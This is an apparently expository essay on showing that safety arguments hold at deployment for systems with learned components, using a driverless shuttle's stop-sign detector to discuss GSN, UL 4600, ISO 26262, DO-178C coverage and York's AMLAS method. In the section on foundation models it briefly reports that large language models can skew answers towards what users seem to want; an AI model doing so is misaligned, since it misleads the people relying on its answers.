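# Showing that a safety argument holds at deployment for systems that use machine learning

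## What a safety argument is and what it takes for one to hold at deployment

A safety argument is the reasoning developers use to try to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write these arguments for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms, aircraft and medical devices, and regulators require them in several of these industries. Developers now also use machine learning in such systems. A driverless shuttle, for example, may detect stop signs with a model that was trained on labelled photographs rather than written line by line. The shuttle's safety argument has to hold for the vehicle that is deployed on the road, which is harder to show than that it held on the test track.

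### Hazard, risk and the safety case

Harm means injury to people or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a vehicle approaching a junction at speed when it should be braking. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, so a rare but catastrophic reactor meltdown and a common but less severe car crash can both be assessed as risks. These definitions of harm and risk follow the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

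A system is considered safe here when its risk is below the level that society tolerates for its use, even if some risk remains. The National Academies point out that this level differs for the same aircraft in commercial and military service. Once the parties agree on a level, it becomes the acceptance criterion. A safety-related system is one whose failure can contribute to physical harm to people, property or the environment, such as the shuttle's brakes or the software that reports a stop sign ahead.

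A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false. Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as test results, analyses or inspection records. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but does not establish. In a slide talk, Koopman (2021), an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, gives a minimal example. The claim is that the system avoids pedestrians, the argument is that it detects them and manoeuvres around them, and the evidence consists of tests, analyses and simulations. Subclaims then cover complications, for instance that the vehicle stops if it cannot manoeuvre. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, distinguishes the argument from the safety case, which consists of the argument and the materials it references.

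### Where safety cases came from

Regulators began by telling engineers what to do. Massachusetts passed a law regulating boilers in 1907 after a series of deadly explosions, and the American engineering code behind it has since grown to more than 16,000 pages. Rushby (2015) observes in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that rules like these deal well with the accidents that prompted them but do nothing to anticipate new ones.

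In Britain, by contrast, a government committee under Lord Robens argued in 1972 that whoever creates a risk is responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. Two years later an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and the new Health and Safety Executive drafted regulations that would have required hazardous sites to produce what was essentially a safety case. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended safety cases for the offshore industry, and the industry adopted them. Reportable offshore accidents in the UK then fell by more than 75% within a decade, according to Rushby. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of any other changes on the platforms in those years.

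British nuclear engineers began writing safety cases, mostly as narrative, after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. In the late 1970s, Britain considered switching to an American reactor design with a computer-based shutdown system, and the engineers found no good way to fit computers into the narrative. They therefore demanded an explicit argument for why the evidence was enough. Still, three researchers wrote in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find the argument. Diagrams made it easier to see, and one of the two notations now in wide use, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), came from the University of York.

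A safety case can also be close to worthless. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the 2006 loss of the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 in Afghanistan, called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have saved the aircraft. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, discusses the accident alongside the objections of Nancy Leveson, probably the best-known critic of the method. She worries that people arguing that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook the rest. The temptation grows if they write the case after the design is finished, when there is pressure to approve the system and little chance of changing it. Hawkins accepts the criticism but blames the way people practise the method. He argues that they should investigate the top claim of a safety case rather than start by presuming it.

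### A small argument in Goal Structuring Notation

In GSN, each claim is a "goal". Arrows run from a goal to the subclaims that support it, and every branch ends in a "solution", which is a pointer to evidence. Between a goal and its subclaims there may be a "strategy", a note on how the writer has divided the claim. Context elements, which define the words in a goal, and assumptions are attached at the side.

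Suppose that a driverless shuttle runs on a fixed route in a town in northern England, from seven in the morning until seven in the evening. It has a camera and a stop-sign detector. The detector is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data and not from written program logic. A minimal argument about it, written out in words, might run like this:

- Goal 1: Stop-sign detector version 4.1, as installed in the shuttle, is acceptably safe for passenger service on the town route.
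- Context for goal 1: "Acceptably safe" means within the failure limits that the project has agreed. "Passenger service" means the published timetable.
- Strategy: Argue separately over the two ways in which the detector can endanger people.
- Goal 2: The detector reports the stop signs on the route early enough for the shuttle to stop. Solution: test results on photographs of the route that the developers had never seen.
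- Goal 3: The detector rarely reports a stop sign that is absent or that does not apply to the shuttle. Solution: logs of supervised drives, in which engineers checked every report.
- Assumption: The shuttle runs only in daylight.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a York method for building safety cases around learned components. The division into two dangers follows its road-sign example. If the detector misses a stop sign, the vehicle may enter a junction at speed. Recognising a stop sign but putting it in the wrong place can be just as bad, because a vehicle on a motorway's main carriageway may cause a crash by stopping for a sign that applies only to exiting traffic.

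These arguments are inductive, meaning that their premises strongly support the conclusion but do not guarantee it. No number of photographs could rule out a stop sign that the detector will miss. Rushby adds that there is no generally accepted method for measuring the strength of an inductive argument, so evaluating a safety case is largely a matter of judgement.

### Training data, test data and generalisation

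Both subclaims about the detector depend on data. In supervised learning, the usual way to build such a detector, people label many images with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs are close to the labels. Paterson and colleagues define the training set formally as a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each an input and its label. They assume that an unknown function *f* produced the labels, and training searches for a function *h* that approximates *f*. A single high-definition video frame contains over six million numbers, so a training set can include only a tiny fraction of the inputs that a camera might deliver.

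Developers want *h* to generalise, which means working on inputs that were not in its training data. They check this with test data, which they hold back from training. But they see the results and may keep adjusting the model until the results look good. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, therefore distinguishes a further set in its guidance on autonomous systems, called verification data, which people independent of the development team may use for assurance. The guidance allows this set to overlap with the others, but from here on the term means only data that the developers never see.

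Even when a check is perfectly independent, good results carry over to new images only to the extent that the new images resemble the old ones. A difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

### What has to be true on the day of release

Before release, a safety argument is best read as a conditional. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a draft safety case for a company it calls RobotCorp, and argues that an assessor at that stage could show at most that the top claim would follow if the assumptions were true, the evidence satisfactory and the known objections answered. On the day of release, all three requirements must actually be met. For a system with a learned component, they amount to four conditions.

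The claims must describe the actual system and its actual use. A claim about "the detector", for example, leaves open which one. In a worked example about an insulin pump, Hawkins ties each loose word in the top claim to a document. The pump is the device in the design document as shipped to wholesalers, and routine use is what the user's guide and the treatment guidelines describe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, has a longer list for learned systems, including the versions of the system and of the model, the acceptable-risk criteria and the operating domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. If the operator sends the shuttle down a different street during roadworks, goal 1 may still be true, but it no longer describes the journey the passengers are making.

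The evidence must apply to the version released. Developers retrain models often, and test results for version 4.0 may not hold for version 4.1, which may do better on average but worse on signs half hidden by a hedge. A claim can also cover updates. RobotCorp's claim, for example, covers one instance of the system and the updates to it over three months. The evidence must then cover those updates too, so someone has to show why tests on today's model are evidence about next month's.

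The assumptions must hold where the system is used. Paterson and colleagues note that the arguments in any safety case hold only while their stated context holds. The National Academies likewise say that the success of the approach depends on operating environments being similar to those the designers considered.

Finally, the remaining doubt must be small enough for the risk. Some doubt always remains, and *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, advises that people who find no negative evidence have probably not looked hard enough. More test data reduces only some kinds of doubt. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) describe a detector that found 2,334 traffic cones in testing and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. They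 convert such counts into belief in the claim, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. With so many cones, the uncertainty was only 0.0008. They then raised it by hand to allow for such things as not knowing enough about the quality of the dataset. More cones of the same sort would have made the estimated detection rate on that dataset more precise without reducing this other doubt. Even if everyone trusts the detection rate, it may be too low for the harm at stake.

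An argument can meet all four conditions when engineers write it and fail by the time of release, even if nobody changes the software. Suppose the shuttle's engineers finish their safety case in June. The sun rises well before seven in the morning and sets after nine at night, so the assumption of daylight is true, and they test the detector in daylight. Approval takes six months. The shuttle enters service in late December with the same model, camera and timetable, but the sun now rises after eight and sets before four. For more than four of the shuttle's twelve hours of service, the detector has to find stop signs in dusk or darkness. The test results are still accurate, but the argument no longer holds because the assumption of daylight stopped being true in the autumn.

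### How UL 4600 defines a valid argument

UL 4600 is the best-known standard built around safety cases for autonomous vehicles. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the current edition, which added driverless trucks to its scope. The standard gives criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable. According to Herd and Heinemann's summary, an argument is valid under UL 4600 if evidence supports all the claims and the evidence is itself valid, meaning that it is based on factual, objective data.

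Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. They call it sound if it is valid and its premises are true. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* adopts a practical version of soundness, in which the premises must be well enough justified to be accepted as true. UL 4600's "valid" is thus closer to the logicians' "sound", and Koopman, in a later definition of a safety case, uses "sound" where the standard has "valid".

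On a quick reading, the shuttle's argument still meets the two conditions in December, because each claim has evidence and the evidence is factual, since the engineers did get those results. On a strict reading it fails, because daylight photographs do not support a claim about a service that now runs partly in the dark. The strict reading is surely better, but it helps only a reviewer who already thinks to compare the photographs with the timetable. Under the four conditions, that comparison is a separate question, as are the version of the model and the amount of doubt left over. UL 4600 also takes these matters into account. Its definition of a safety case refers to a given application in a given environment, and it provides for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service that can show a claim to be false. Herd and Heinemann also stress that an argument can lose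 its validity over time, as the data shift or the surrounding system changes.

### The York list of barriers

Stating the conditions is much easier than showing that a learned component meets them. In 2018 a research programme at the University of York listed the obstacles to approving robots and autonomous systems, and the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Critical Barriers to Assurance and Regulation (C-BARs)* presents them as fourteen questions. It defines a barrier as a problem that must be solved for a given system or domain. Otherwise, a safe system may stay off the market, an unsafe one may reach it, or accidents may provoke a backlash.

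Four of the questions concern evidence. The programme asked which verification methods work for AI components, and whether there is any good measure of how much of a model's learned decision space the tests have covered. It asked a matching question about validation, which has to cover the environment instead. It also asked how developers can show that their training and test sets cover enough of the environment to justify even controlled use. Because many of these systems cannot be tried out in their real surroundings beforehand, it asked when simulated results are sufficient, alone or with other evidence. Another question, close to the shuttle's trouble in December, is how to assess a capability that works in a factory, such as a mobile robot's obstacle avoidance, before anyone relies on it in a hospital.

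According to a note at the foot of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's list, some systems are denied approval because nobody has yet overcome the barriers, while others are approved because there is no agreed way to assess them and the regulatory framework gives no grounds for rejecting them.

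## Why machine learning strains the assurance methods built for conventional software

Engineers have long gained confidence in safety-related software by writing down what it must do, tracing each requirement to the code, and reviewing and testing the code more heavily where a failure could do more harm. Much of this still works when a system has a learned component. The method fails mainly where it relies on a complete written description of what the component should do, or on someone being able to read how the component does it.

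### How the conventional standards build confidence

IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems in many industries, DO-178C covers aircraft software, and ISO 26262 covers road vehicles. Under all three, engineers start from hazards. The shuttle's brake controller, for example, is an ordinary program that applies the brakes when it receives a stop-sign report. If it ignored a report, the shuttle could enter a junction at speed. Engineers write a safety requirement to prevent this, break it down into a detailed design, and write code for each part. Then they work back up, testing each unit of code against the design, the assembled software against its requirements, and the vehicle against the original safety goal. Engineers call this process the V model, after the shape of its diagram.

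As they work, developers record links in both directions between requirements, code and tests, a practice called traceability. An assessor can then go from a requirement to its code and tests, or from a line of code to the requirement behind it. Reviewers also read the code, and static-analysis tools check it for errors without running it.

How much of this work a project must do depends on an integrity level. ISO 26262 has four, from A to D, with D for the highest risk. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reproduces a table from the standard on handling errors in the software architecture. The table lists graceful degradation, in which a system keeps a reduced service going after a fault, as "highly recommended" at levels C and D, and independent parallel redundancy as highly recommended only at D.

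In aviation, the level also determines how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the rules of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. Engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that those tests exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A, the most critical, adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires engineers to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. If the tests leave some code unexercised, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may do something that nobody asked for.

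### Five principles behind the standards

The standards differ a good deal in wording and detail. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, identify "4+1" principles that they find in all of them, often only implicitly:

- Developers define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards.
- They preserve the intent of those requirements when they break them down into detailed ones.
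- They show that the software satisfies the requirements.
- They identify and mitigate any hazardous behaviour of the software.
- Their confidence in the other four matches the software's contribution to risk. This is the "+1", because it applies to all the others.

No item in the list refers to code, so the list can apply to a learned component as it stands. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, similarly concluded that the regulator's assessment principles are strong, but that the guidance on applying them needs interpretation and new reasoning for machine learning.

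### From the hazard to the requirement

Some infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients, had a fault called key bounce. The software could read one keystroke as several, so a nurse who entered 10 millilitres an hour might set the pump to 100. Hawkins and colleagues use this example to show why a safety requirement has to name a specific failure, since a general one such as "the software shall work correctly" would not have led anyone to check the keypad.

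Engineers can write requirements of this kind for the stop-sign detector because they know that it may miss a sign or report one that does not apply to the shuttle, and they know what could follow from either error. Salay and colleagues accept that developers can state the high-level requirements for a learned component completely and trace them to hazards. But they see a difficulty in ISO 26262's definition of a hazard as a source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. A driver may stop watching the road because the steering assistance seems more capable than it is, and an accident could then follow even though nothing malfunctioned.

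### From the requirement to the component

In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway, killing two of the 70 people on board. The high-level safety requirement was for the spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, to deploy only on the ground. The software classed the aircraft as on the ground if each main landing gear carried over 12 tons. For the spoilers, wheels turning faster than 72 knots also counted. The aircraft touched down banked to one side, with weight on only one gear, and the wheel skimmed over the water without spinning fast enough. Hawkins and colleagues stress that the software met its specification, but the detailed requirements had lost the intent of the original one.

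Someone could at least read the Warsaw rule and ask whether an aircraft might be on the ground without satisfying it. A learned component has no such rule. Developers turn the requirement "recognise stop signs" into a detector by running a training procedure on labelled photographs. The National Academies describe the training examples as the component's specification. This specification is necessarily incomplete, and it may differ from the requirement in ways no one wrote down. Suppose the people labelling the shuttle's photographs drew a box around every visible stop sign, including those facing side streets. The detector could then reproduce the labels perfectly and still stop the shuttle for signs that apply only to traffic on the side streets.

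*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) also points out that an assessor cannot trace a network's weights, the millions of numbers set by training, to entries in a requirements document. The paper also attributes this problem to neural networks not being deterministic, which is misleading because a typical trained image classifier gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image. The link between the requirement and the weights is statistical, a point the paper itself quotes from a study of neural networks in aviation.

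Salay and colleagues, following earlier work by Spanfelner and others, doubt that anyone could fully specify a task such as recognising a pedestrian, even with more careful documentation. People seem to learn such categories partly from examples, and machine learning is attractive because it can do the same. Engineers can write partial specifications, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, and use them to reject some false detections, but no list of such rules fully defines a pedestrian.

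A neural network can be much easier to assure when a full specification does exist. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concerns aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose advice already exists as a four-gibibyte lookup table. The paper uses small networks trained to reproduce the table and adds smaller lookup tables for the entries the networks got wrong. For the horizontal system, the networks covered 99.65% of cases on average, and the networks and smaller tables together took up 4.76 mebibytes. Engineers could check every entry because the original table gave the right answer for each one. No such table exists for photographs of stop signs, so the missing specification is a bigger obstacle than the use of a neural network.

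### What coverage shows about an if-statement

A safety requirement is of little use unless someone checks that the software meets it. Inadequate testing contributed to NASA's loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, when a software error probably shut down the descent engines too early. Engineers check software by combining tests with reviews and analysis, and they use structural coverage to judge whether they have tested enough.

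Suppose the shuttle's brake controller should brake if there is a stop sign (A) or an obstacle (B) ahead. A programmer might write "and" instead of "or", or forget to check for obstacles. The table shows what each version of the code would do.

| Test | Correct code: A or B | Mistake: A and B | Mistake: A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, no obstacle | Brake | No braking | Brake |
| Obstacle, no sign | Brake | No braking | No braking |
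| Neither | No braking | No braking | No braking |
| Both | Brake | Brake | Brake |

Together, the tests "both" and "neither" make each condition, and the decision as a whole, both true and false, yet all three versions pass. The tests "sign, no obstacle" and "neither" would catch the version with "and" but not the one that leaves out the obstacle. MC/DC of the correct code takes the first three tests in the table, which show each condition changing the outcome while the other stays the same. These tests catch both mistakes. They would still miss a version that brakes for a sign or an obstacle but not for both together, so even tests that meet MC/DC can't prove the code is correct.

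In general, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) needs at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* inputs, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. Real avionics code has included decisions with 36 conditions or more. With 36 inputs, MC/DC could take as few as 37 tests, while an exhaustive check would take about 69 billion, or nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

### What coverage shows about a neural network

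A neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through an activation function. A common one, ReLU, outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, which amounts to an if-statement.

Imagine a toy stop-sign detector with one neuron and two inputs. The input *r* measures how red an object is and *o* measures how closely its outline matches an octagon, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Training has produced the formula *h* = max(0, *r* + *o* − 1), and the detector reports a stop sign if *h* exceeds 0.5.

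A new stop sign with *r* = 0.9 and *o* = 0.9 gives *h* = 0.8, so the detector reports it. A grey van with *r* = 0.1 and *o* = 0.2 gives *h* = 0, so the detector reports nothing. These two tests exercise both outcomes of the neuron and of the final comparison, which gives full branch coverage. Each decision contains only one condition, so the tests also achieve full MC/DC. But a faded stop sign with *r* = 0.4 and *o* = 1 gives *h* = 0.4, and the detector misses it.

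Suppose training had instead produced *h* = max(0, 2*r* − 1). The same two tests again give 0.8 and 0, and coverage is still complete. But this detector does not use shape, so it would report a red pillar box as a stop sign.

A programmer can also put a wrong threshold in an if-statement, but the conditions in ordinary code usually stand for situations that someone meant to distinguish, such as an obstacle being present or absent. One test can then reasonably represent many similar cases. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) makes this point and adds that developers cannot enforce the meaning of an individual neuron, only study it afterwards. A real detector takes millions of pixel values as input, and nobody has assigned meanings to the divisions that its neurons make among them. Defects can therefore go undetected between test cases, as a diagram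 in the ONR report illustrates with two examples.

*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl et al., 2017) argues that MC/DC becomes either trivial or almost intractable for a neural network. If the activation function is a smooth curve, the neurons contain no branches and one test is enough. With ReLU, the number of possible combinations of branches grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Read literally, though, MC/DC requires only two outcomes for each neuron, not every combination, so full coverage means as little as it did in the toy example.

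*DeepXplore* (2017) tested 15 networks, including image classifiers, driving systems and malware detectors, and found that ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to execute every line of code in each one. *DeepXplore* proposed measuring neuron coverage instead of code coverage. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds some threshold for at least one input. With a threshold of 0.75, the same ten inputs activated at most 34% of the neurons.

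One problem with neuron coverage is that the result depends heavily on what counts as an activated neuron. In *DeepXplore*, all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits activated only 57.7% of the neurons in a small network called LeNet-1. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports 100% coverage of LeNet-1 from two images, because most inputs activated all the neurons.

Other researchers adapted MC/DC itself. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes a family of measures that require tests to show each neuron in one layer independently affecting each neuron in the next. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tried one of these on 200 sets of 1,000 images. Sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial inputs, which are images altered to make the model fail.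 The correlation was −0.54, but it should have been positive if coverage indicated good tests. The experiment was small, with one network and one method of altering images, and the result may not carry over to naturally difficult images.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) finds that the value of a well-regarded coverage measure from 2023 can fall by up to 10.42% if the same tests run in a different order. Coverage measures may still help developers find unusual inputs, and *DeepXplore* found thousands of errors while using one. But DO-178C uses coverage to judge whether software has been tested enough, and nobody has shown that a particular level of coverage establishes this for a neural network.

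### Behaviour that nobody asked for

A Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur in 2005 gave false warnings, and its autopilot behaved dangerously. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly stopped using it. After a restart, however, the software no longer treated it as faulty, and when the backup also failed, the software went back to using it. Hawkins and colleagues note that engineers could have anticipated this only by systematically looking for hazards in the software design. The standards discuss that search less than any other activity behind the principles.

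Learned components cause problems where conventional standards were already weak. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. In conventional software, an unwanted function often occupies lines of code that no requirement accounts for, and structural coverage analysis can reveal them. The reliance on snow came from the same weights that recognised bears, so there was no separate code for this analysis to find. Retraining may also replace one unwanted dependence with another. Salay and colleagues warn that training can produce a structurally different model even when the data is unchanged, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

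Engineers can plan for a detector's failure without knowing why it fails. As Salay and colleagues point out, faults in a learned component show up as incorrect outputs, like most other software faults. The shuttle's engineers can therefore work out what happens after a missed sign in the usual way, but they have much less information for predicting which signs the detector will miss.

### Confidence that matches the risk

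Boeing 777 pilots would have no fallback if the primary flight computer failed, so the computer's developers had to produce evidence of the highest standard, including mathematical proofs. The Sizewell B nuclear power station has both a computerised protection system and a hard-wired one, and these are independent enough that the computerised system could have a lower integrity level than it would have needed alone.

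A high integrity level is harder to reach with a learned component, because its developers expect it to make mistakes. The National Academies report that the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, is 97.0%, while safety-critical systems commonly require an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. They conclude that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap.

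The conclusion is reasonable, but the two figures are not on the same scale. The accuracy figure comes from a 2019 paper on a network called EfficientNet, so it is not a current record. It also appears to be a "top-5" score, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. EfficientNet's accuracy with one guess was 84.3%. The score is the proportion of photographs labelled correctly, so confusing two breeds of dog lowers it as much as missing a stop sign.

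The one-in-a-billion figure is a requirement on a whole system. In civil aviation, where it is most familiar, it refers to catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Comparing an accuracy score with this figure requires converting errors per image into dangerous failures per hour, which depends on facts that the score doesn't include.

Suppose that the shuttle passes 20 stop signs an hour, that the detector processes ten images of each, and that it misses the sign in 3% of images. One detection is enough to make the shuttle stop. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing a sign in all ten images is 0.03¹⁰, and the shuttle misses about 10⁻¹⁴ signs an hour, far below one in a billion. But a hedge that hides the sign in one image probably hides it in the next. If the detector misses a sign either in every image or in none, it misses 3% of signs, or 0.6 an hour, which is far too many,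 even though the accuracy per image is the same. Even then, a missed sign leads to a crash only if something else is in the junction. The National Academies are right that system design has to make up the difference, but their comparison cannot show how large it is.

### What Salay and colleagues found in ISO 26262

The 2017 study of ISO 26262 by Salay and colleagues is the most detailed early check of a conventional standard against machine learning. They reviewed the standard's ten parts and found five areas where a learned component needs different treatment from other software: hazard identification, fault analysis, the use of training sets, the extent to which machine learning replaces the system's architecture, and the software techniques that the standard lists.

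The list contains 75 techniques, of which 34 apply to individual units of software. Salay and colleagues sorted these 34 into three groups. Some apply directly to a learned component, usually because they treat the software as a black box. Testing values at the edge of the permitted range is one example. Others, such as code walkthroughs, need adapting, because reviewers cannot read a neural network line by line but might find another way to examine it. About 40% do not apply at all. For example, the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose is irrelevant to a neural network, which has no named variables.

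The percentage is less informative than it looks because it gives a naming rule the same weight as a major testing method, and because Salay and colleagues sorted the techniques using their own judgement. More importantly, most of the highly recommended techniques that still applied belonged to the lower integrity levels, so the standard offered least where the risk was greatest. Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard should specify the purpose that techniques must serve. For example, it could require accepted ways of making the software clearer instead of banning repeated variable names.

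Salay's group went further in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), which adapts each requirement in the software part of ISO 26262 for supervised learning and adds new ones to fill gaps. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. It was still in development when the 2017 study appeared and came out in 2022. Standards bodies have also begun to write documents specifically for machine learning.

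Aviation has moved more slowly. In June 2026 the industry's first dedicated standard for AI, ED-324, was still in development, with a target of December. A month later, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, warned that existing standards may be inadequate for systems that use AI. The report tries out an alternative called Overarching Properties, in which a developer argues that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the product implements it correctly, and that anything else in the product does no unacceptable harm. These properties resemble the 4+1 principles, and they leave open how developers obtain the evidence. Paul, Prince and colleagues applied them to a hypothetical system that uses cameras and neural networks to line an aircraft up with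 the runway after touchdown, and assigned it the highest assurance level for the research. The exercise therefore shows how such an argument might look, but not whether anyone could support it.

### How well the conventional methods work

All this can make conventional software seem better supported than it is. A test result for the shuttle's detector at least measures how often it fails under certain conditions. For conventional software, an integrity level mostly determines how carefully people must work, and an assessor infers from the careful work that the software will seldom fail. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, call this step a "large inductive gap" and propose closing it with an explicit argument about the product itself.

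There is little direct evidence that the step is justified. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, acknowledge that aviation software has a good safety record, but say that little is known about whether the standards work, or even what that would mean. The two NASA researchers organised a workshop in 2014 on how to find out. A fair test would be difficult because serious failures are rare, and because companies that follow the strictest standards probably also have more money and more experienced engineers, so a good record could have several causes. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, adds that the standards disagree with one another. Hayhurst and colleagues, in their tutorial on applying DO-178B, concede that no one had found an objective way to measure software quality by testing, and say this is partly why the industry relies on structural coverage.

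The criticism is fair, so nobody should reject a learned component merely because its developers cannot complete every step in DO-178C. But whatever explains aviation's record, people built it with software whose requirements they could write down and whose code they could read. An airline that put a neural network through the applicable parts of the same process could not assume that the record would carry over. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that classical assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave, and that this is infeasible for machine learning. The detector's measured error rate only partly makes up for that lack of understanding, because statistical testing has limits when the tolerable failure rate is very low.

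### End-to-end and foundation models

So far, the learned component has only reported stop signs to a conventional program. In an end-to-end system, a single model turns raw sensor data into driving commands. Salay and colleagues cite a network that produced steering commands this way, without separate software for finding lanes or planning a path. If the shuttle worked like this, it might produce no stop-sign reports to check. The claim that the detector reports signs early enough would no longer apply, and engineers would have to judge the driving as a whole.

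A system trained end to end would also lack the division into units that the V model depends on. Researchers may find parts of a trained network that seem to handle road signs, but Salay and colleagues warn that this structure can change arbitrarily after retraining on slightly different data. In some cases, an end-to-end system also needs exponentially more training data than one with a programmed architecture. Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end learning and should allow machine learning only in individual components.

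Foundation models are very large models that developers train on immense, varied datasets and then adapt to particular tasks. They could help with safety work, for instance by translating requirements from ordinary language into a formal notation. But using them as components makes most of the problems in this section worse. The National Academies say that the size of the models and their training data has made it virtually impossible so far to trace or explain their outputs. They add that large language models can produce made-up results or skew their answers towards what the user seems to want. According to *RACC* (2026), which proposes a coverage measure for language models, most existing structural coverage measures for neural networks take too much computing power at this scale. They also treat all neurons alike, although many have nothing to do with safety.

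It is also harder to know what a foundation model has already learned from. The shuttle's engineers can keep verification data away from a detector they train themselves. If they adapt another company's foundation model, they may not know what was in its original training data, which could have included photographs of the town's stop signs from the internet. A good result on those photographs would then be weaker evidence that the model can recognise signs that are new to it.

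## Stating the safety claim and turning it into measurable requirements

Engineers can state how often a stop sign detector may miss a sign, how often it may report one that isn't there, and in what conditions these limits apply, even though nobody can write down everything that makes an object a stop sign. To set the limits, they start from the possible harm. They describe where the system will operate, decide how much risk is acceptable there, assign part of that risk to the learned component, and express that part as something they can measure.

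### Three levels of argument

Researchers at the University of York have published methods for different levels of this work. The narrowest, AMLAS, is for a single learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide it into six stages:

1. Scoping: decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet.
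2. Requirements: translate these into requirements on the model.
3. Data: specify and collect the data for training and checking the model.
4. Learning: train the model.
5. Verification: check the finished model on data that the developers have not seen.
6. Deployment: install the model in the system and test it there.

At each stage, engineers also fill in a template for part of the safety argument. They may have to return to an earlier stage. If the finished detector fails in fog, for example, they may need more foggy photographs or a different requirement.

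In the first stage, engineers write the requirement without referring to machine learning. In the AMLAS guidance's example, a car must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, from 50 metres away. In the second stage, this becomes a rule that no box the model draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that contains the whole person. Engineers then check that the new rule keeps the original intent by asking experts to review it or by simulating a system that obeys it. The translation is often difficult. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* points out that a vehicle may need to identify every stop sign in time to stop comfortably, but that it is not obvious how accurate the model must then be or what its data must cover.

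An AMLAS argument includes the explicit assumption that the component has the right requirements. If engineers overlooked a hazard earlier, the detector could meet every requirement and the shuttle could still be dangerous. *The missing link* (2022) describes this as a general weakness in automated driving. Safety requirements applied to the whole vehicle, and the safety cases that researchers had proposed for perception components included no argument connecting them to those requirements.

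*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is a companion to AMLAS that covers the whole system. It splits the claim that a system is sufficiently safe into one claim about its defined operating context and another about what happens outside it. Over eight stages, engineers define the context, identify hazardous scenarios, describe how the system should operate safely, and pass requirements down through the design. At each level, they look for new failures that the design might introduce. When the requirements reach a learned component, they use AMLAS.

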